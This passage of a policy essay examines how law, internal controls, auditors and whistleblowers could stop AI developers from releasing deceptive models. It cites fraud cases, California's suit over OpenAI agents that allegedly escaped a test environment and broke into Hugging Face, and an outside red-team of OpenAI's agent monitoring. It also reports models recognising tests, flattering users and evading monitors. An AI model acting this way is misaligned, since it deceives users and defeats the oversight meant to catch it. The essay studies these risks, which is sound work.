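Other changes reduce the risk for senior people. An executive order in May 2025 discouraged criminal enforcement of regulations, especially where no proof of a guilty mind is needed. The government is therefore unlikely to extend the responsible officer doctrine to AI soon. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric truck company Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of fraud. The trial featured a promotional video of a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling down a hill. Milton maintained his innocence. One pardon probably has little effect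 on most employees, but it gives a well-connected founder some reason to think a conviction might not last.

### Founders who lied about AI

Prosecutors have brought several cases over false claims about AI, mostly against the heads of small companies. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors allege that it automated effectively none of the purchases, and that contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand. Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted.

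Paul Roberts's case is closer to deceptive testing. He ran Kubient, an advertising company whose AI tool was supposed to detect fraudulent clicks. Kubient told investors that the tool had succeeded in trials on customers' data, but those trials had not taken place as described. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

In August 2026 a federal jury in Nevada convicted Brent Kovar, who had taken about $24 million from at least 400 investors. *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Kovar had promoted his company as using AI software and that prosecutors called it a classic Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. *Las Vegas Crypto Con Man Gets 12 Years* (McClallen, 2026) reports that he was sentenced in December. Also in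 August, a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman of falsely telling investors that his start-up's automatic trading platform was already running. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that his co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. The platform was apparently not sold as AI, but the lie was much like the one Saniger allegedly told.

None of these cases required new law or examining a model's weights. The defendants allegedly or provably told investors that something existed or worked when it did not, and took their money. A large developer that released a deceptive model would be much harder to prosecute because it would have a real product that mostly worked. The falsehood might be a single misleading figure in a long safety report that dozens of people had edited.

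### California's false-statement rules

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers some statements that fraud law might miss. It bars developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it.

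The law exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. So a company could break the rule by sincerely relying on tests it had good reason to distrust. Such a violation is easier to prove than fraud or willful blindness, since the state would not have to show that anyone believed the model was dangerous.

But the law is narrow. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or by escaping control. The invented model's false claims in ordinary conversations would not qualify. The law also doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable they are.

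The penalties are also modest. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller developers too, but the penalties apply only to large ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. The law provides no prison term and no fine for the executive who made the statement.

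### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The case concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

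Bonta had subpoenaed the company in late September. He alleges it answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI officials told his office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

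The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. In a criminal case, the difference between ignoring and missing could decide the verdict, because someone who ignored a sign may have been willfully blind, while someone who missed it was at most careless. A civil claim of unfair competition doesn't depend on the distinction, because the state doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. The case isn't a straightforward example of a knowing release, since the alleged deception is about OpenAI's safeguards and the models were experimental.

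The penalty of up to $2,500 applies to each violation, and a court can count many violations. In a case about pelvic implants, a judge found that a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary had violated California's unfair competition and false advertising laws 275,195 times. At $1,250 each, the penalties came to nearly $344 million, according to the California Court of Appeal, which later reduced the total to about $302 million. The older laws could therefore cost an AI company far more than SB 53 would.

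The complaint names two OpenAI organizations and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but no executive. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, also wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the Florida Attorney General's Office calls "reckless and willful conduct". Florida's suit is also civil, concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, and includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against the company, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April. In response to the states' lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI has said that it built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

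### Which charge would fit misleading an evaluator

Suppose a developer gives an external evaluator a specially trained model and says it is the one customers will get. Two managers know this is false. The evaluator publishes a favorable report, and the developer releases a worse model.

If the evaluator is a federal agency, the managers have made a false statement to the government, and because there are two of them, prosecutors could also charge them with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It wouldn't matter that the developer had volunteered for the test. If the agency had already opened an investigation, prosecutors might also charge obstruction.

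Most of this would not apply if the evaluator were a private organization. Prosecutors could still charge wire fraud if the managers used the favorable report to win paying customers, or securities fraud if they used it to mislead investors. But they would have to show that the managers deceived one party to get money from another, which is roughly what prosecutors failed to prove against Forkner. If the model was free and the company only wanted a better reputation, prosecutors would have difficulty identifying any money or property the managers were after.

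California's false advertising law might cover a brochure that repeated the evaluator's result. Shouse Law, a law firm, explains that false advertising can be a crime if the speaker knew or should have known the claim was false. That is a lower standard than fraud requires, but the offense is only a misdemeanor, and the statement must be connected with selling something. SB 53 isn't limited to public statements, so it could apply to what the managers told the evaluator in private. But the statement would have to concern catastrophic risk or the company's own safety framework, and only the company would pay any penalty.

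The main gap is that no general US law makes it a crime to mislead a private AI evaluator. For financial auditors, the SEC adopted a rule after the Enron scandal that forbids officers and directors of public companies to mislead the accountants who audit their books. A willful violation can be a crime, and prosecutors don't have to find an investor who lost money. A similar rule for AI evaluators would let prosecutors charge the two managers for the lie itself. It would not cover an executive above them who never learned that the models were different.

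## Internal controls that could stop a deceptive release

Prosecutors can act only after a company has misled someone. Internal controls can work earlier, by giving particular people the job of looking for deception and the power to hold up a release when they find it. How effective that power is depends largely on whom they report to. At Wells Fargo, for example, the risk officer for the division where staff were faking sales reported to the head of that division.

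### Three checks and one manager

Consider an invented AI developer that runs three checks before every release. Testers examine the model, a safety reviewer reads their results, and a lawyer compares the results with the sales claims. Each check stops a deceptive release half the time. If the checks are independent, a deceptive model gets through only when all three fail, so together they catch

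$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875,$$

or 87.5% of deceptive releases.

Now suppose all three people report to the manager in charge of the launch. They always notice the problem, but they give way when the manager insists on launching, which happens half the time. Because the checks then succeed or fail together, they catch only 50% of cases, the same as a single check, and adding more reviewers under the same manager would not help.

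Most companies are probably somewhere in between. If the checks are independent but the manager overrides every objection in one launch out of five, the checks stop 0.8 × 87.5% = 70% of deceptive launches. Adding reviewers could never raise this above 80%, but removing the manager's power to override objections would raise it to 87.5%.

### Targets and pay

A company can intervene earliest by easing the pressure to meet targets. If staff can get a release date moved without being punished for asking, they don't have to choose between missing the deadline and cheating.

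AI developers can evidently delay work when the chief executive wants to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in 2026 that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes new safeguards as guiding the pace of its work. But this came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it is little evidence of whether an engineer with a private doubt could get a delay.

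Safety goals can also create pressure to meet targets. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet that goal. These commitments make it harder to drop safety work quietly, but they could also tempt the people responsible for a goal to overstate their results, so someone else should grade their progress.

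Companies can also change what people gain from a launch. In 2017 Wells Fargo's board took back about $75 million in pay from John Stumpf and Carrie Tolstedt, on top of earlier forfeitures. Stock exchange rules now require listed US companies to recover executives' bonuses after correcting serious errors in their accounts, even if the executives were not at fault. A false safety report would not trigger those rules, which cover only pay that depends on financial results.

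An AI developer could hold back part of the launch team's bonus until it has compared the model's behavior in real use with its test scores. This would reduce the incentive to release a deceptive model but not eliminate it, since many employees own shares in the company. AI developers publish little about how they pay the people who run launches, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them delays bonuses this way.

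### Testers outside the product team

Separation of duties means that nobody can both do a piece of work and approve it. This can stop a team that finds a deception in its system from leaving it there. Daihatsu did not separate these duties for many of its crash tests.

A separate title is not enough to make a reviewer independent. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, but Boeing still pays them. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX reported that 39% of these employees who responded to a 2016 internal survey said they had perceived undue pressure.

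*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it as well. They want to release it soon, so they may play down worrying results without meaning to. Some developers therefore have a separate team run further tests before release, using prompts that the development team can't see. Google's model cards describe tests of this kind. Hiding the prompts also makes it harder to train a model, deliberately or by accident, to do well on them. However, the separate team still reports any problems it finds to people at the same company.

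Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a testing team even exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A company could largely settle such disputes by publishing who its testers are and whom they report to.

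### Approving changes to training and hidden instructions

Someone who wants to build a deception into a model has to change its training or its system prompt. If every change needs a second person's approval, one employee can't do this alone, and a permanent record with both names shows who made and approved the change. Software companies often handle changes to their code this way, and xAI promised something similar for Grok's prompts after incidents in 2025.

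Volkswagen had a kind of approval process, but it failed because the approver took part in the deception. The head of engine development authorized the steering-wheel check. A record of his approval would at least have made it harder for the company to blame a few engineers later.

Requiring approval works less well against accidents. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI seems to have asked permission to expose a model's reasoning to its graders, because nobody intended to. To catch such errors, the developer needs automated checks of what the training run rewards, as well as the engineers' account of it.

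Anthropic plans to go further once AI can do most of its research. It would keep logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behavior by employees, among other things. It also recommends that at that stage every leading developer restrict what everyone, including its chief executive, can do with its models. That restriction would deal with the manager in the invented example, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such industry recommendations on its own.

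OpenAI wants approval to begin well before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Stopping at that point would cost much less than cancelling a finished product. OpenAI says it is still working on a framework for this.

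### Signing for a safety claim

Divided knowledge protects senior people. In the earlier example, the vice president approves a 2% error rate without hearing that the tester measured 11%. A named sign-off makes one person vouch for the claim, so the vice president would have to confirm in writing that the figure is consistent with every relevant result the company holds. A careful vice president would ask the tester before signing. Signing without asking would give prosecutors better evidence.

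The United States adopted this approach for company accounts after the Enron scandal. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years for willfully certifying a false one. A false certification doesn't always lead to a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the law, said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

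Signing probably does not make people more honest by itself. A 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The researchers later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. If a signature does help, it is more likely because the signer expects to answer for it.

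Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, must approve each risk report. This makes them responsible for the report as a whole, which is less demanding than having a named person vouch for each important number in it.

### Who can block a release

Three leading developers have published rules about who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The table summarizes Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025.

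| | Who decides | Who else has a formal say | Who checks that the company followed its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and an outside trust, in some cases | An outside reviewer, about once a year |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | The board, which can reverse the decision | A committee of the board |
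| Google DeepMind | Internal review councils | Not specified | Not specified |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether to release a system also benefit from releasing it. This is closer to the one-manager version of the invented example than to the one with independent checks. The boards are the main exception, but Anthropic's board normally hears about a risk report only after the executives have approved it.

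Anthropic's executives can't decide alone to go ahead if their argument depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve. This adds a check on the excuse that someone worse will get there first.

Anthropic also promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. They can compare the internal report with the public one, so they would be better placed to notice an omission than most of Cruise's employees were.

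The annual outside review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. In 2024 the company reviewed its own first year under the policy and reported several lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late, according to Anthropic (2026). It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Its openness about small lapses is reassuring, but an outsider would have been better placed to judge how serious they were.

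*Path to Astra* reports that when OpenAI applied its framework to Astra in September 2026, the model became its first to be rated "Critical" for hacking ability, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was willing to give its own product an inconvenient rating, but the rating measured what the model could do, and a model rated harmless on that basis can still deceive its users. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself was under revision.

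### Internal audit and the three lines

Internal auditors examine whether a company's other controls work. In companies that use the "three lines" model, the first line is the staff who make and sell the product and manage its everyday risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who help and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board, not to the executives. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies.

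Internal audit is especially useful against willful blindness. Suppose the chief risk officer tells the board that a model makes false claims in 2% of conversations. Internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that number. An auditor might ask who chose the test questions, whether anyone had run the replay and, if not, why the team had postponed it. Outside directors work part-time and mostly know what executives tell them, so without an auditor they may never learn that a replay was possible.

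Wells Fargo's internal auditors didn't stop the fake accounts. According to the bank's independent directors, the auditors had generally found that the retail division's controls for detecting and investigating sales violations were effective. In a sense the controls were effective, since the bank kept catching and dismissing employees who cheated. But the auditors did not investigate why so many employees were cheating. An AI developer's auditors could make the same mistake if they confirmed that every safety test had taken place without asking whether the model could recognize that it was being tested.

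Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people doing it. Research on whether internal audit reduces fraud is encouraging but limited. Paul Coram and colleagues (2008) used a survey of 491 organizations in Australia and New Zealand and found that those with internal audit were more likely to detect and report fraud. However, they studied theft from the organization, which managers want to stop. Managers may not want anyone to stop a deception that helps sales.

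Matthew Ege (2015) found less misconduct by managers at American companies with better internal audit, even after he accounted for the quality of the board and the external auditor. The internal auditors' competence seemed to matter most. The link may exist only because honest managers hire better auditors.

Schuett found no public evidence that the leading AI developers had set up internal audit functions, though he noted that they might have done so without disclosing it. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks developers to give their boards the kind of assurance that internal audit provides. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need and whether to hire them from outside. Outside auditors may be more independent, but the developer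 would have to trust them with its most valuable secrets.

### Tests under conditions of real use

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen worked because the cars' software did not detect that the cars were being tested. European regulators learned from this and, since 2017, have required carmakers to measure new models' emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is to run the replay on real requests before every release, which can stop both engineered and emergent defeat devices.

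Developers can also watch a model while only their own staff are using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes testing a model's alignment and closely monitoring its behavior at this stage. Employees give the model real work, though they may use it differently from customers.

After release, OpenAI uses AI systems to search ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood worsened, and then for anything the model did to cause it. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. But a search that starts with unhappy users could easily miss a model that flatters people, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, because many users enjoy flattery.

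Replays are also harder for AI agents than for chatbots. With a chatbot, a developer can send an old question to a new model and compare the answers. But an agent changes files and visits websites as it works, so after a few steps the new model may be in a situation the old one never reached.

### Who chooses the outside auditor

External evaluators can stop a deceptive release even when everyone inside the company has given in to pressure. The best evidence on whether they do comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. The factories had to have their emissions audited, and each one chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59% actually did.

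Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the auditing system for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging a language model. Still, it would be surprising if AI evaluators were immune to the incentive to please the companies that hire them.

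Anthropic has tried to keep its external reviewers independent. It may not choose reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve its choice. Reviewers can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. However, Anthropic guarantees a review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers models that could automate its research, or if the trust asks for one.

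### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave two outsiders unusually deep access to test the system it uses to watch its own AI agents for misalignment. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks at the company, from July 21 to August 11. One worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the other for Redwood Research. They could read internal code and documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site.

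*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that evaluators estimated that 75% to 94% of the work done by agents running on OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For the company's internal coding agents, the figure was 99.2%. When the evaluators arrived, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs. They also found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked this.

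Nobody could have estimated this coverage by testing a released model. If OpenAI had claimed that it monitored all its agents, the two evaluators could have contradicted it. But their 61-page report went to OpenAI's staff, and the public version leaves out some details for security reasons. The evaluators examined the system as it was on July 21, not the improvements OpenAI was then making.

The same two organizations also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the team had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the data they had received was too limited. OpenAI was evidently willing to help, but it also decided how much the investigators could see.

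Anthropic, like OpenAI, has allowed this. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. The tester found several new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on its Opus 4.6 model.

### Evaluators who stay longer

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need access throughout development. Apollo points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before outsiders usually see it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can learn about by testing the finished model. Apollo tests AI models and would gain work if companies followed this advice, but its argument is good. An evaluator who had seen only the final model could not have known that its training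 had penalized suspicious reasoning.

In September 2026 Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception and other misbehavior. This review comes close to what an internal auditor would do.

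This appears to be less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. OpenAI says the program fulfills its commitments under a separate agreement with the White House.

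Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so if it reports finding no deception, readers will know whether its search was thorough or narrow. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. None of the arrangements described here gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a release.

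### The White House accord

OpenAI was referring to a voluntary accord it signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies and the Trump administration agreed on some, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

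On paper, this covers all three lines and an outside auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company will also hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. The accord would be stronger if someone else assigned the auditors and occasionally repeated their tests.

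### Compliance programs and monitors

Since 1991, US sentencing guidelines have rewarded companies for having compliance programs. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that companies therefore adopt cosmetic programs, which reduce their legal liability without changing what employees do.

Marie McKendall and colleagues (2002) compared large American companies' ethics programs with their records of workplace safety violations. Companies with more elaborate programs did not have fewer violations, and the researchers saw hints that some used the programs to deflect blame. Companies with bad records may have more reason to set up a program, which would hide any benefit.

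Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen (2009) reached a more positive conclusion after surveying 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. Formal systems were associated with somewhat better management of compliance, but managers' values and the resources they provided also mattered. The companies reported on their own practices, so they may have exaggerated.

A court or prosecutor can also make a company accept an independent monitor, who reports on whether the company is keeping its promises. Volkswagen had one after its plea. Boeing's 2021 agreement did not require one, and prosecutors later concluded that the company had broken the agreement. The contrast may suggest that monitors help, but two companies are too few to establish whether they work. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no way of measuring whether such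 agreements reduced corporate crime.

There is better data on monitors in police departments. Li Sian Goh (2020) estimated that court-supervised reform agreements with a monitor reduced killings by American police by about 29%. Monitors may do less well against deceptive products, because deaths are easier to count than misleading claims. A judge could also enforce these agreements, and a monitor whom a company hires voluntarily doesn't have a court's backing.

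### For and against voluntary controls

Almost all the AI controls described here are voluntary. The best argument for voluntary controls is that companies can introduce them before legislators know what to require, and correct them when they don't work. Laws can then build on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Some are also expensive, which suggests they aren't just for show. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

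A voluntary promise can also become partly binding if a large developer puts it in the safety framework that SB 53 covers, though the developer can still change the framework.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, it replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason was that less careful developers would get ahead if it paused alone. That may be true, but any company could use the same reasoning to drop a promise that put it at a disadvantage.

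Other industries' experience is not encouraging. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a program that American chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster. It had no penalties for members who ignored it, and members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) found that industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with clean-air law were more likely to keep the promise where regulators were watching closely.

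This suggests that voluntary controls work best when someone outside the company can check them and impose a penalty. Anthropic's own policy similarly says the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough.

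## How often insiders report fraud, and what happens when they do

A whistleblower, a current or former employee who reports wrongdoing, can tell investigators where to look. Employees expose more large corporate frauds than any other single group outside management, but these are still a small share of the frauds that probably take place. Someone inside Daihatsu exposed its rigged crash tests in 2023, 34 years after the oldest violation investigators found. Many Volkswagen employees knew about the defeat device, but outsiders with portable instruments exposed it.

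### Who brings fraud to light

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using a search of roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors about 10%, and the SEC 7%.

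These figures depend on who is credited with exposing each fraud. People usually call Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower in that case, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which had raised the alarm earlier. They also could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists, so the true share of frauds exposed by employees may be higher.

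In their later work, Dyck and colleagues estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit (alleged) securities fraud in an average year. If their estimate that only a third of frauds come to light also fits the 1996–2004 cases, the share of all frauds that employees were the first to expose would be

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{152}{216} \times 0.17 \approx 0.04,$$

or about one in 25. This leaves out any fraud that an employee stopped early by warning a manager, because the public never heard of it.

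Tips seem more effective when the employer is the victim. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases its members investigated, mostly theft and corruption by a company's own staff. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24% of the cases. The examiners chose which cases to submit, so these may not be typical. Like internal audit, tips may also work less well against a deceptive product that sells well than against theft.

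### What people say they would do

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) tested whether people would report an unethical request when they had almost nothing to lose by doing so. A formally dressed experimenter told each of 149 students in Amsterdam that he was planning a sensory deprivation study. He said that people in an earlier trial had panicked and hallucinated, and that he had refused to let some of them stop. He then asked the student to write a statement persuading friends to take part, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the dangers.

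The experimenter left the student alone for a few minutes in a room with a mailbox and some forms from the university's research committee. Students who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously. The study did not exist. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what a typical student would do.

| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported |
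|---|---|---|---|
| What the 149 students did | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| What others said they would do | 4% | 32% | 65% |
| What others expected of a typical student | 19% | 44% | 37% |

The students who made predictions were far too optimistic, especially about themselves. So if most of a company's staff say in a survey that they would report a fraud, the company has learned very little about whether they would.

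Fear for their careers can't explain the students' silence, since they had no job to lose and could report anonymously. But they had only a few minutes to decide and no colleague to consult, and some may have assumed that the committee would reject the study anyway. Nine of the 14 who reported had first written the statement as asked, so people who comply at first may still report later.

### Why people stay silent

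Employees often aren't sure what they have seen. A tester may notice that a model behaves oddly without knowing whether it is deceptive. The tester also may not know what the company has told outsiders, as most of Cruise's employees didn't.

Reporting can also feel like a betrayal. Adam Waytz and colleagues (2013) found that people who had just written about fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. A tester who has worked late with the same team for a year probably feels more loyal to the team than to customers they have never met.

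People are also less likely to act if they think someone else will. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

Employees may also doubt that a report would achieve anything. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programs, unsure whether the regulator would investigate, and worried about retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or threats. Retaliation is a greater threat to someone who would struggle to find another job, as Equitable Growth points out about employees who don't report sexual harassment.

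People who helped with a fraud have another reason to keep quiet, because reporting it could incriminate them. But that risk can also push them to report it before someone else does. Dyck and colleagues thought that a wish to avoid legal liability played a part in 35% of the cases where they could identify the employee who reported the fraud.

### When thirty people know

It is tempting to think that a company can't keep a secret that many people know. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 employees know about a deceptive product and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is

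$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79,$$

or about 79%.

Now suppose that in half of companies, managers listen to bad news and each of the 30 employees has a 10% chance of reporting. In the other half, employees have seen people punished for objecting, and nobody reports anything. The average employee still has a 5% chance of reporting, but the chance that someone does is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³⁰), or about 48%, and telling more employees could never raise that chance above 50%.

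Long-running frauds fit the second version much better. If each employee had an independent 5% chance of reporting each year, the chance that 30 employees would all stay silent for nine years would be about one in a million. In the second version, it would be about one in two. Volkswagen's engineers began developing their device in 2006 and it stayed secret until 2015, while Daihatsu's cheating lasted much longer.

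Long silences could also mean that each person is very unlikely to report, though some Volkswagen engineers were evidently willing to speak, since several objected. They took their objections to the same few people, so if one failed to stop the fraud, the others were likely to fail too, as with reviewers who all report to one manager.

People also take cues from each other. In another experiment in 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Someone reported it in only three of eight groups of three, compared with the roughly 98% of groups expected if each member had acted independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone. Each student could see that the others were staying calm, and may have concluded that nothing was wrong.

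### Trying inside the company first

Most whistleblowers go to their employer first. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed people who helped the US government bring fraud cases against drug companies, and found that 18 of the 22 insiders among them had first tried to fix the problem internally. The SEC reported in 2016 that about 80% of the employees who won its whistleblower awards had raised their concerns inside the company or believed their supervisors already knew. Both figures cover people whose cases succeeded, so they may not describe everyone who reports.

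In the ACFE cases, whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32%). This works well if the supervisor is honest and has some power, but an engineer whose supervisor ordered the deception needs another way to report it.

In the ACFE's data, the median fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000 at organizations with a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. This is only a correlation, and organizations with hotlines tend to have other controls too.

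In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies, using data from a company that runs such systems. They summarized an earlier version in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Use that was one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years. Companies with more internal reports did not have more reports to regulators.

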